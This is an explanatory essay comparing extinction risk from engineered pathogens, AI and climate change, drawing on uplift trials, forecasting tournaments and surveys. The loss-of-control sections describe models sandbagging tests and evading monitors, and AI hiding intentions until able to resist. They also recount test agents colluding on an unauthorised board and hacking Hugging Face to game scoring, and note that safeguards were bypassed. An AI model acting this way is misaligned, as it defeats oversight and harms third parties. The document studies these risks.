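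Sotos also imagines a future in which hospitals worldwide employ a million people who engineer viruses every working day to treat cancer. To keep the risk of catastrophe to 1% over ten years, each of them would need a yearly P below one in a billion, which he suspects is impossible given human nature.

These figures describe a possible future. Sotos puts E today at about two, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia because of their nuclear arsenals. Publishing a paper about genes does not make someone able to design, produce and spread a civilisation-ending disease. Sotos also assumes that every attack succeeds, and his values of P are round numbers that no measurement supports. Better defences would reduce E, but he doubts they would keep it at zero for long. Each new kind of attack might need its own defence, which governments would have to manufacture and distribute in time.

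Sotos calls his survival times a best case for any given average P. That is true if some people are known to be more dangerous than others, but not if nobody knows how dangerous people are in general. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the risk of catastrophe is 30% a year and a 90% chance that it is zero. The average is 3% a year, and a known risk of 3% a year would compound to about 95% over a century. But the risk over a century in this example is only 10%, because there is a 90% chance that there is no danger at all. Compounding a guessed average over many years can therefore make the outlook seem much worse than the evidence warrants.

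Sotos's work grew out of an earlier model by Cooper (2013), which suggests that even repeated catastrophes might not cause human extinction. Cooper imagined 10 billion people, each with a one-in-ten-million chance a year of releasing a disease that kills about half the population. That implies about a thousand attacks in the first year, enough to destroy civilisation almost at once. Yet in his model humanity lasts for 8,000 years on average before its numbers fall below 4,000, his threshold for extinction. The likely reason is that a smaller population contains fewer attackers. With 300,000 people left, there would be an attack about every 33 years. A population growing by 2% a year doubles in 35 years, so births would roughly replace the people killed, though real survivors might not have such large families.

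### The bet between Rees and Pinker

In 2002 Rees predicted on Long Bets, a website for long-term wagers, that "bioterror or bioerror will lead to one million casualties in a single event". The event had to happen within a six-month period starting no later than 31 December 2020. In 2017 Pinker bet $400 against him, with the winnings going to charity.

Pinker argued that few people want senseless destruction, and fewer still have the knowledge and discipline to engineer a disease. Complex plots also tend to fail through mistakes, defections or surveillance. In the simple model, he thought p and s were very small. Rees was more worried that N would grow as more people acquired the means. He argued that even one success would be too many if the damage spread around the world, and that a single disaster could end a long record of steady progress.

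Covid-19 then caused far more than a million casualties. The bet excluded natural pandemics, so the winner depended on where the virus came from. When the bet came due in January 2021, most experts thought the virus had passed to humans from animals, which would have made Pinker the winner. But he and Rees agreed they could not dismiss a leak from the Wuhan Institute of Virology, a Chinese laboratory that studied coronaviruses, and postponed the decision.

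Rees and Pinker agreed on a rule for their bet in 2022, according to the science writer Matt Ridley, who believes that the virus came from the laboratory. Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, at least two of eleven named public health agencies had said that a laboratory origin was more likely than not. The rule came from a question that a user called Tamay had written for the forecasting website Metaculus. The question closed with the answer "No" in January 2025, so Pinker won.

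The agencies' silence was poor evidence about the virus. Ridley pointed out that most had expressed no view, and that one, Public Health England, no longer existed. In *Betting men*, a letter to *The Spectator*, Pinker (2024) admitted that the original terms had been too vague and that winning did not answer the scientific question. He had told Ridley that he put the probability of a laboratory leak at 0.6. Rees also thought that the odds had come to favour a leak, so both men had come to believe that the loser of the bet was probably right.

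Fortune (2024) reported that there was still no consensus when the deadline came. In January 2025 the CIA judged a laboratory origin more likely, but with low confidence, and according to Fortune (2025) it had reanalysed existing intelligence rather than found new evidence. An expert group appointed by the World Health Organization published its final report in June 2025. Its chair thought that most of the scientific data supported an animal origin, but the group had not obtained the information it needed to assess a laboratory accident, according to ASCP's *WHO Expert Group Unable To Determine Consensus Answer On COVID-19’s Origin* (2025).

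An undisputed win for Pinker would have been weak evidence that the danger is small, because Rees would have had a 58% chance of losing even if the yearly chance of such an event had been 3% from 2003 to 2020. If Rees had won undisputedly, that would have been strong evidence that a laboratory accident can kill millions of people. But Covid-19 killed perhaps 20 million, about a quarter of 1% of humanity, and large states, trade and industry survived it.

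## What does AI add, as a tool and as an actor?

Aum Shinrikyo's staff could not ask outsiders for help without risking discovery, but an AI system might have answered their questions without alerting anyone. If people lost control of AI, it could also cause a catastrophe without a human attacker. Researchers have begun to measure how much AI helps attackers, but concern about loss of control still depends much more on argument.

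### Can a chatbot turn a novice into a virologist?

Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI system than without it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public test of uplift in a biology laboratory. An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of program behind chatbots, which learns from large amounts of text to answer questions and follow instructions.

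In the summer of 2025, the researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the best models then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. Participants worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Their only instruction was safety training and some general advice on using chatbots. Their tasks imitated the main steps in making a virus from a known genetic sequence, although the only virus they made was harmless.

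Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference that small could easily be chance. The AI group did somewhat better along the way. More of them managed to keep human cells growing (69% against 55%), they did so about six days sooner, and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the tasks. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have hindered people a little, made no difference, or more than doubled their chances. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison. In the same analysis, the overall gain across the core sequence was about 1.3 times, again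 with an interval that includes no effect, so small gains did not seem to add up.

The trial was too small to settle whether AI helped people finish the core tasks. If AI made people 1.4 times as likely to finish, about seven of the 77 would be expected to do so instead of five. A difference of two people is very hard to distinguish from luck. Hong and colleagues calculated that even if AI had doubled the odds of finishing, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. They had expected many more successes. Subject experts and superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate predictions) had forecast that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish.

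The models often suggested the wrong genetic sequences or materials, and the novices did not know enough to notice, which helps explain the result. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what careful handling looks like. Over the eight weeks, the people with AI came to see it as less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

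The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 chatbots did not turn novices into virologists in eight weeks. A real attacker would also have to equip a laboratory in secret and combine the separate steps into one project, which the trial did not require. However, an attacker might have years instead of weeks, more practice with AI, and a newer model.

### Why the tests disagree

Other tests suggest much more uplift. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that examines advanced models, asked people without a scientific background to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the odds of writing a workable set were 4.7 times as high for people with AI as for people with only the internet (interval 2.8 to 7.9). This figure compares odds, not probabilities, so if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, about 54% of the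 AI group would have.

The Institute also found that the best models scored almost 90% higher than human experts on questions about failed experiments. The models have since improved. NDTV Profit reported that by 2026 their instructions for work with bacteria scored close to nine out of ten for feasibility, on a scale where a score below five means that something essential is missing. SecureBio, which tests AI systems for biological risks, reported that one unreleased model scored higher on a virology test than any other model the organization had tried.

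These findings are compatible with the trial's because the studies measured different things. A language model can do nearly all the work of writing instructions, but somebody still has to carry them out with steady hands and recognise when the cells look unhealthy. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, also reports that untrained people more often lack skill than knowledge. In addition, most written tests use questions that experts wrote in technical language, whereas a novice might not know what to ask, or which part of a confident answer is wrong.

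An exam compares a model with a scientist, while the trial compares a person using a model with a person using a search engine. A model could therefore beat every expert in an exam and still give little extra help to someone who could have found a good video.

The UK AI Security Institute reports that novices have succeeded at difficult laboratory tasks with AI, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. But Hong and colleagues' trial found no link between heavy use and success in growing cells. The trial is the better evidence on this point, because the Institute gave no success rates or comparison group for its finding, and its heaviest users may have been the most determined.

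Written tests show large gains and the laboratory trial a modest one partly because the tests cover newer models. Testers can give a new model the same written questions as soon as they have access to it, but a laboratory trial takes months to plan and run, and companies release several new models in the meantime. The laboratory result comes from models that are now more than a year old. It would be wrong to assume that its figure of 1.4 applies to a model released in 2026, or that practical help has grown as fast as scores on written tests.

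The risk may depend more on whom AI helps than on how much it helps on average. In the earlier invented example of 30,000 capable people and 270,000 novices, making the novices 1.4 times as likely to succeed raises the risk over a century from 28% to only 29%, but giving the same help to the capable people raises it to 36%. Trials with beginners could therefore miss most of the danger if AI mainly helps people who already have laboratory skills.

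### The developers' own thresholds

Some AI companies define levels of ability that they consider dangerous and announce whether a new model has reached them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has two such levels for chemical and biological weapons. According to the summary *CB Threat Models*, a model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as a science degree, make or obtain a known type of weapon and use it with potentially catastrophic results.

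Anthropic's CB-2 threshold concerns new weapons. Anthropic used to describe it as helping moderately resourced teams with expert support. ConductAtlas's *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* noted that a model must now be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic called this a clarification, but the new wording seems harder to satisfy, because a model could make an expert team much faster without replacing its best members.

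In its June 2026 assessment, *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic treated its newest model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 abilities. It called the CB-2 judgement "much less clear" than for earlier models, and thought that Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In July Anthropic again treated a new model, Claude Opus 5, as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and it later decided that Mythos 5.1 also fell short of CB-2. MCNAIR's outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination*, points out that that decision depended heavily on tests that take a lot of human work and are hard for outsiders to repeat.

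As a precaution, Anthropic treats a threshold as reached and adds stronger protections when it can no longer show that a model is safe without them. The CB-1 decision therefore does not mean that the company has seen a science graduate build a weapon, which partly explains how the decision is consistent with a trial in which novices gained little. The company also judges its own products, usually from written work. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), one of Anthropic's trials gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The other six companies the Institute examined had reported no comparable trial.

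### Who has asked for help?

In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed five cases from the previous months in which working scientists had used Claude for biological research that could support weapons development (*Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, 2026). Three cases involved viruses and two involved toxins. Anthropic did not claim that any of the scientists intended harm, and it left out their names, institutions and countries. It also said the cases were not evidence of an imminent threat.

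The same research might lead to a vaccine, a painkiller or a weapon, so the company often could not tell which of these the work was for. Its filters confined one researcher to its weakest models, whose help it judged to be mostly clerical. In other cases the filters let the work through because it resembled ordinary medical research. One service that resold access to Claude also began using another company's more permissive model for requests that Claude refused, so strict rules at one company had limited effect.

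A few days earlier, Google had reported a much cruder attempt, according to Capital FM's *Anthropic blocks possible attempt to use AI to make biological weapons*. Someone had asked its Gemini model for a complete guide to making biological weapons. Such an open request is relatively easy to refuse, but Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's work on these threats, said nobody in his company's cases had announced a wish to kill everybody.

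These disclosures are evidence that skilled people want AI's help with dangerous research. They reveal very little about lone attackers, because companies can report only what they notice, and they cannot see what someone does with a model on a private computer. The UK AI Security Institute found that the best freely downloadable models were only four to eight months behind the best commercial ones, and that people can cheaply remove their built-in refusals. It also found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested, although getting past the biological safeguards took 10 minutes of expert work on one model and more than 7 hours on another released six months later. Safeguards can give people time to prepare vaccines, air filters and better checks on suppliers, but they will not keep an ability out of everyone's hands for long.

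AI's uplift is clearer in attacks on computers. Anthropic says that even lone individuals can now create threats that would have been impossible a year earlier (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*). Several attackers in Anthropic's September cases kept up campaigns against many victims that until recently would have taken a team of specialists. An AI system can carry out the steps of a computer attack itself, so the user doesn't need the hands-on skill that laboratory work requires. Data theft will not end civilisation, and a computer attack would have to disable power, water or weapons on a huge scale to come close. But in most of the operations the company described, AI systems were already doing or coordinating the work while people chose the targets.

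### When the system is the actor

If an AI system also chose the target, and people could not stop it, the danger would differ in kind from global warming or a lone attacker. People who fear loss of control emphasise that such a system could make plans, respond to countermeasures and copy itself.

| Source of danger | Can it plan? | How does it respond to countermeasures? | How does it multiply? |
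|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide | No | It doesn't | It accumulates only as people or nature release more |
| Virus | No | It evolves without foresight | It reproduces in living hosts |
| Lone attacker | Yes | With new plans, until caught or killed | By persuading other people to join |
| AI system out of control | Yes, if capable enough | With new plans, possibly many at once | By copying itself onto suitable computers |

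Governments can improve climate policy by trial and error, at least until the damage becomes irreversible, because the sea does not plan ways around a sea wall. An AI system that understood people's plans, however, could act before they did, for example by hiding its intentions until it was strong enough to resist them.

Planning also makes safety harder to test. The UK AI Security Institute calls it "sandbagging" when a model deliberately does badly in a test to hide an ability. Its researchers found that models could sandbag when told to, sometimes subtly enough that automated monitors missed it. Other research shows that models can sometimes tell a test from ordinary use. Climate measurements can also be inaccurate, but the atmosphere doesn't behave differently because it is being measured.

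One of the main protections against terrorist groups is that any recruit might betray the plot. Copying an AI system removes this protection, because the copies would not have to be recruited and might all share a flaw in the original's aims. Police can end a lone attacker's plan with one arrest, but stopping an AI system with many hidden copies might require finding every one.

Threats of punishment might not work either. Broad and Metz point out in *AI could possibly end humanity* (2026) that fear of retaliation makes states reluctant to use biological weapons. But the threat of retaliation does little to deter a person who is willing to die, and nobody knows how it would affect an AI system.

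Broad and Metz also list some ways people fear AI could destroy humanity. It might use a biological weapon, drones or nuclear bombs. Or it might gradually take over the world's economic resources until people could no longer get food, housing or medicine. The gradual version could happen without a system escaping from anywhere. Companies and governments might connect AI to power grids, financial markets and weapons because it was useful, and depend on it so heavily that switching it off would cause a disaster, even if the AI did not resist. People have found it hard to give up coal for a similar reason.

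The argument still depends on several conditions holding at once. A system must have aims that conflict with human survival, enough ability to pursue them against opposition, access to the physical world, and some way to survive attempts to shut it down. Human extinction would also require the system to keep causing harm after it gained control, either because people were in its way or because it used resources they needed to live. A system that only escaped onto a few rented computers would meet hardly any of these conditions.

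The UK AI Security Institute has tested models on simplified versions of the tasks a system would have to perform to copy itself across the internet, such as obtaining computing power. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The models were better at acquiring money and computers than at installing themselves on those computers and staying there. The Institute thought they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and it had seen no model spontaneously try to copy itself or deliberately underperform on tests. These findings were reassuring about the systems of 2025, but scores had risen so fast that it was unwise to rely on the findings for long.

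### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that had no part in the test. An agent is an AI system that carries out a series of actions by itself instead of only answering questions. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well its agents could perform computer attacks. From 11 to 13 July, many of them attacked Hugging Face, whose website distributes AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably been responsible and moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

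METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, published its findings in August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). About 1,200 agents were supposed to be working in isolation, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

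This is valuable evidence because it happened outside a simulation and a separate organisation examined it. Philosophers had long argued that a system with a harmless goal might take harmful steps to achieve it. Here, hundreds of agents broke into another company's computers, apparently in order to do well in a test. They also cooperated on a scale that no terrorist cell has managed in secret. OpenAI did not identify its own agents until a week after the attack had ended, so its ability to switch them off did little to help Hugging Face during the attack.

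The incident is much weaker evidence about extinction. The agents were taking part in a test of hacking, so it is not surprising that they could hack and tried to. Nothing in METR's account suggests that they wanted to harm people, gain political power or survive after the test. About 500 of them did not join in, which counts against the idea that copies will always act together. OpenAI contained them once it knew what they had done. The attack shows that present systems can exceed their limits and do damage before anyone understands what is happening, but not that they could keep control of anything against determined human opposition.

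Dismissing the incident because the agents' aim was narrow would also be a mistake, since most of the argument about loss of control concerns badly chosen goals and careless supervision, not hatred. A stronger system could do far more harm for an equally trivial reason. The July attack provides very little evidence about whether people could then correct such a system.

### The sceptics

The computer scientist Oren Etzioni, the first head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, thinks such a system is still very far away. He told Broad and Metz that if he had to choose, he would worry about an escaped virus killing millions of people rather than an escaped AI.

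Etzioni's choice is probably right if the question is what might kill a million people next year. Viruses have already killed millions, and some have probably escaped from laboratories. A virus needs no electricity, money or computers, and nobody can switch it off. An AI system runs on expensive machines that people own and maintain, and it would have to overcome many obstacles that a virus does not face.

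The ranking can change when the risks are compared by their chance of causing extinction. Unlike a virus, a hostile AI system could in principle look for survivors or prevent them from rebuilding. It might therefore be less likely than a virus to kill a million people, but more likely to kill everybody. Etzioni's comparison also treats the virus and AI as separate dangers, although somebody might use AI to make the virus that escapes. His statement that dangerous AI is far away is the part most vulnerable to new evidence. The July attack showed that an AI system has escaped its test environment, but it does not refute his statement, because the agents killed nobody and OpenAI contained them.

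Other critics think fear of AI has more to do with psychology and culture than with evidence. James Hammitt, who directs Harvard's Center for Risk Analysis, told Broad and Metz that people tolerate familiar risks and fear new ones, which is why they worry more about flying than about driving. Zack Korman, who founded an AI security company, recalled that effective altruists at Oxford, whose movement tries to use evidence to do the most good, were worried about AI before it was powerful. He thinks they now interpret every event in light of that old story.

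A prediction made before the evidence existed deserves some credit if the evidence later supports it, but little if its supporters would have counted any result as support. If people who believe in the danger take bad behaviour as models revealing their intentions and good behaviour as models hiding them, nothing could count against the theory. They should therefore treat evidence of good behaviour, such as the Institute's failure to find spontaneous sandbagging, as some reassurance, though not proof.

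The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026), argues that the AI industry has imposed the story of extinction on everyone else. He was responding to the uproar over Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the industry of "gambling with our lives". Another Anthropic researcher supported Coxon, and Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, called that researcher's high estimate of the danger "not unreasonable".

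Ball complains that journalists assumed the people making the technology must know best. In his view, technology companies have drawn on a long tradition of stories about intelligent machines and cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions others cannot understand. Warning that the product might end the world therefore makes both the product and its makers seem more impressive. The companies also present technical progress as inevitable, which makes it seem pointless to ask whether they should build such systems. Ball objects more to letting the industry decide what the argument is about than to any particular estimate of the risk.

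He is right that building a system does not make someone an expert on extinction. An engineer may know how a model learns without knowing how an army, a farm or a government would cope with it. People who take jobs in AI safety are also more likely than others to believe the danger is great, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. And a company may have financial reasons to make its models sound powerful. Ortutay reports that Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public that autumn.

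But the industry did not invent the story. Bostrom listed badly programmed superintelligence among the main causes of extinction in 2002, long before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, and Ball himself mentions Bostrom's later book and the warnings of the physicist Stephen Hawking. Hinton left Google to speak more freely, and Coxon has left the industry. A company that wanted only to impress investors would have little reason to welcome news that its agents had attacked another firm. Financial interest can lead companies to exaggerate distant dangers or to play down immediate ones, so one cannot tell from the interest alone whether they are overstating or understating the risk.

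Even if every executive were insincere, the danger might still be real, just as a drug company might profit from warning people about a disease that is in fact deadly. The sensible response to Ball's complaint is to give more weight to tests that outsiders run and publish, and less to what employees of AI companies believe. On present evidence, this would lower confidence that AI is very likely to cause extinction, because outsiders have confirmed some of the necessary abilities and a serious loss of supervision, but nothing close to permanent human defeat. It would not reduce the estimated risk to zero, because the same evidence is consistent with AI systems simply not being strong enough yet.

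### Is an AI-assisted pandemic an AI risk?

Suppose a biology student uses an AI system to make a virus that she could not have made alone, and the virus ends civilisation. This would be a pandemic, a mass murder and a misuse of AI, so anyone who ranks the dangers has to decide which category to count it under.

Published lists of AI risks often overlap in this way. A survey of 272 experts, reported by NDTV Profit, had separate entries for AI developing dangerous capabilities and for AI-enabled cyberattacks and weapons. A model that can design a weapon belongs under both entries. The survey's five highest probabilities add up to about 90%, but the sum isn't useful because a single disaster could fall under several entries.

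The choice can reverse a ranking. The following probabilities of an existential catastrophe within a century are invented, and assume that only one of the four events can happen:

- One person causes a pandemic without needing AI: 1.0%
- One person causes a pandemic that would have been impossible without AI: 1.5%
- People lose control of an AI system: 2.0%
- Global warming causes the catastrophe: 1.2%

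The true total is 5.7%. What an analyst reports depends on where the AI-assisted pandemic goes.

| Where the AI-assisted pandemic goes | Mass harm by one person | AI | Global warming | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only under mass harm by one person | 2.5% | 2.0% | 1.2% | 5.7% |
| Only under AI | 1.0% | 3.5% | 1.2% | 5.7% |
| Under both | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.2% | 7.2% |
| Under neither | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.2% | 4.2% |

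Mass harm by one person ranks first, second or last depending on how the AI-assisted pandemic is counted, although the risks themselves are the same. Global warming moves from third place to second when the pandemic is left out of the entry for one person. Counting the pandemic twice overstates the total by 1.5 percentage points, and omitting it understates the total by the same amount. An omission is easy to overlook because a specialist in disease might base an estimate on past attacks, which involved no AI, while a specialist in AI might consider only loss of control, and each might assume that the other had covered the AI-assisted pandemic.

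An analyst could divide the 1.5 points equally, giving 1.75% to mass harm by one person and 2.75% to AI. That keeps the total correct, but the equal split is arbitrary because the student needed both the AI system and the biological materials. Removing either would have prevented the whole disaster.

When deciding how to spend money, it is more useful to ask how much risk each remedy could remove. In the invented example, perfect safeguards against the misuse of AI would prevent 1.5 points of risk but do nothing about loss of control. Perfect defences against disease would prevent 2.5 points, because they would work whether or not the attacker had used AI. Both remedies together would still prevent only 2.5 points, rather than 4.0, because each would prevent the same 1.5 points of risk from an AI-assisted pandemic.

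If an AI system escaped human control and attacked people with an engineered pathogen, AI would be the cause, but air filters and vaccines might still save people. An estimate of AI risk should therefore include some of the benefit of these defences. AI may also help scientists develop them, and a complete estimate would subtract the catastrophes AI prevents from those it makes possible. Nobody can yet do this reliably, because researchers have run only one large laboratory trial of how much AI helps novices and have hardly measured how much it helps defenders.

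## What probabilities have been put on the three, and how were they reached?

The published probabilities for AI, engineered pathogens and global warming are judgements, because there are no earlier human extinctions from which to calculate a rate. Some people judge the whole question at once, while others start from the record of smaller disasters or split the question into steps. Researchers also pool many people's answers in the hope that their errors will cancel out.

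### Base rates and chains of steps

A base rate, which is how often something has happened in the past, is a fairly good guide to the risk from natural hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. Our species has survived for at least 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. If natural hazards had carried a 1% risk of extinction each century, the chance of surviving that long would have been 0.99^2000, or about two in a billion. At 0.1% a century, it would have been about 14%. The natural risk is therefore probably not much above 0.1% a century and may be far lower, though only survivors can make this calculation, which biases it somewhat.

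Power stations, genetics laboratories and computers did not exist for nearly all of that time, so the long record helps little with man-made dangers. Forecasters can instead start from laboratory leaks or terrorist attacks, but they must then guess how often a disaster that kills thousands would grow into one that kills billions. Historians might one day have enough cases to say how often the smaller disasters happen, but they could not learn from any record what share of them would kill everybody.

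The philosopher Joe Carlsmith broke the risk into a chain of steps in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) and estimated the probability that each would happen by 2070 if all the earlier ones did.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| People become able to build AI systems that plan and act strategically at a high level | 65% |
| They have strong reasons to build and use them | 80% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
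| Some systems in use seek power in very harmful ways | 65% |
| They permanently take power from nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplied together, these come to about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%.

A chain of probabilities lets critics identify exactly which step they doubt, but small changes to several steps can greatly change the result. If each of the first five probabilities were ten percentage points higher, the result would be 12%, and if each were ten points lower, it would be 1.8%. An author can also make almost any event look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps, especially if readers forget that each probability assumes the earlier steps have already happened. And a chain covers only one route to disaster. Carlsmith's, for example, leaves out people who deliberately use an obedient AI system to kill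 others.

Halstead built several models of this kind for global warming. He struggled to get the direct risk of extinction above 1 in 100,000, even over all future time.

### Ord's estimates

The best-known comparison of the three dangers is a table in Ord's *The Precipice*. It puts the risk of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at 1 in 10 from unaligned AI (roughly, AI whose aims conflict with human values), 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 each from climate change and nuclear war. Ord repeated these figures in a February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*. They are his best guesses after studying the evidence, and he did not calculate them with a formula.

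Ord warned in the book that each figure "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower", so the risk could be about 3% to 30% for AI, 1% to 10% for engineered pandemics, and 0.03% to 0.3% for climate change. The ranges for AI and pandemics overlap, so his table only weakly supports ranking AI above pandemics. The range for climate change is well below both.

Ord's estimates may be off by more than a factor of three. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, a commentary written soon after his book came out, found that margin surprisingly precise for such a subject and argued that even the number of zeros might be uncertain. If the climate figure could be thirty times too low and the pandemic figure thirty times too high, we could no longer be sure which risk is larger.

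According to the commentary, Ord also did not define "unaligned AI" clearly. He wrote mostly about a system that seizes control, but he also mentioned a gradual handover of power to machines and deliberate misuse by people. If his 1 in 10 covers only the seizure of control, his total for AI should be higher. Another concern in the commentary was that people might start from the numbers in Ord's table and adjust them too little, since hardly anyone else had published such a complete set.

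In the 2024 talk, Ord said which risks he thought had changed but gave no new numbers, because the old ones were rounded and none had changed much. He thought climate risk had fallen, since both very high emissions and very high climate sensitivity had become less likely. He thought nuclear risk had risen because Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals was due to expire, and the MacArthur Foundation, which had provided about 45% of the money for work on nuclear arms reduction, had stopped funding it.

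He found the outlook for pandemics mixed. Scientists had produced Covid-19 vaccines within a year, compared with a previous record of ten years, and better air filtration and genetic sequencing could help against almost any germ. But governments spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next pandemic, and researchers kept making viruses more dangerous. Chatbots could also give more people the knowledge to misuse biology.

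Ord's view of AI was also mixed. Companies were racing one another, but governments had begun to pay attention. The leading systems at the time were language models, which had been trained on a huge amount of writing about human values and were not inherently agents, so the scenario he had emphasised in his book did not directly apply to them. Ord expected that people would be able to turn language models into agents, and companies have since done so, which makes this less reassuring. Those agents include the hundreds that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

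### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

One person's guesses might reflect his temperament, so the Forecasting Research Institute had people with different views argue with one another in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in AI, biology, nuclear weapons, climate or existential risk in general. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) reports the results.

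The superforecasters and experts first made forecasts alone. They then discussed them in teams of their own kind, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. They could revise their forecasts at each stage. The organisers offered money for accurate forecasts and persuasive explanations. Because nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction, participants also had to predict what the others would say, and the organisers could score those predictions immediately.

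The median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1%, and the median expert put it at 6%. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. For engineered pathogens, they were about 0.01% among superforecasters and 1% among biology experts. The experts' estimates were therefore about 8 times as high as the superforecasters' for AI and about 100 times as high for pathogens.

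The tournament had no question on how likely climate change was to cause extinction or kill a large share of humanity. The climate experts who took part answered questions about temperatures and clean energy, but their answers cannot be turned into a probability of catastrophe. The tournament therefore provides no evidence about whether warming ranks above or below the other two risks.

The organisers also asked about a lesser disaster, the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Superforecasters thought AI more likely than nuclear war to cause extinction (0.38% against 0.07%), but nuclear war more likely to cause the lesser disaster (4% against about 2%). The two answers are consistent because a nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people and still leave many survivors.

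Months of argument barely changed anyone's mind. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the Institute's later attempt with 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI. The worried group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12%. Together they looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds, but the best one was expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

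The two groups agreed much more about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause severe harm to humanity, including a large fall in population, over the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon the danger would arrive, which helps explain why arguments about whether machines could ever be dangerous had so little effect.

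### What AI researchers say

Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) covers its 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. The latest round took place in December 2024, but AI Impacts did not publish it until September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). In that round, AI Impacts asked how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

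The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%. The mean is higher because a few very high answers raise it without affecting the median. If five people answer 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%, the median is 5% but the mean is 13.2%. Neither number represents all five views, and quoting only one in a headline hides the disagreement.

Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the researchers in the 2024 survey put the chance of extinction at 1% or less, and another quarter put it at 25% or more. He argues that outsiders can usually trust experts who agree, but that here "the field can't agree on anything". He is right that a median of 10% is not a consensus on 10%, but his claim goes a little too far, because about half the researchers gave at least 10%, and even 1% would be alarming.

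The answers also depend on the wording of the question. Researchers gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. Asked when every occupation could be automated, they gave a date of 2098. The two events sound almost the same, and Portfolio reports that AI Impacts could not fully explain the 56-year gap. People who are this inconsistent about a familiar subject are unlikely to have precise views about extinction.

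University College London's Centre for Responsible Innovation asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open-ended question about what worried them most. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reported that the answers did not fit the image of a field preoccupied with extinction. This can be consistent with the probability estimates, since someone may think extinction has a 5% chance and still worry more about fraud or surveillance, which are already happening.

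Another recent survey found more concern about human misuse of AI than about AI systems pursuing unintended goals. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported that more than half of the researchers surveyed wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. The survey appears to be one that the news site Cybernews conducted with 103 researchers in early October. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 37.9% of them considered human misuse the greatest risk of the next ten years, while 28.2% chose effects on society such as concentrated power and 20.4% chose unintended goals. Playtech gives no probability of extinction from the survey, so the results cannot be compared with Ord's figures. The sample is also small.

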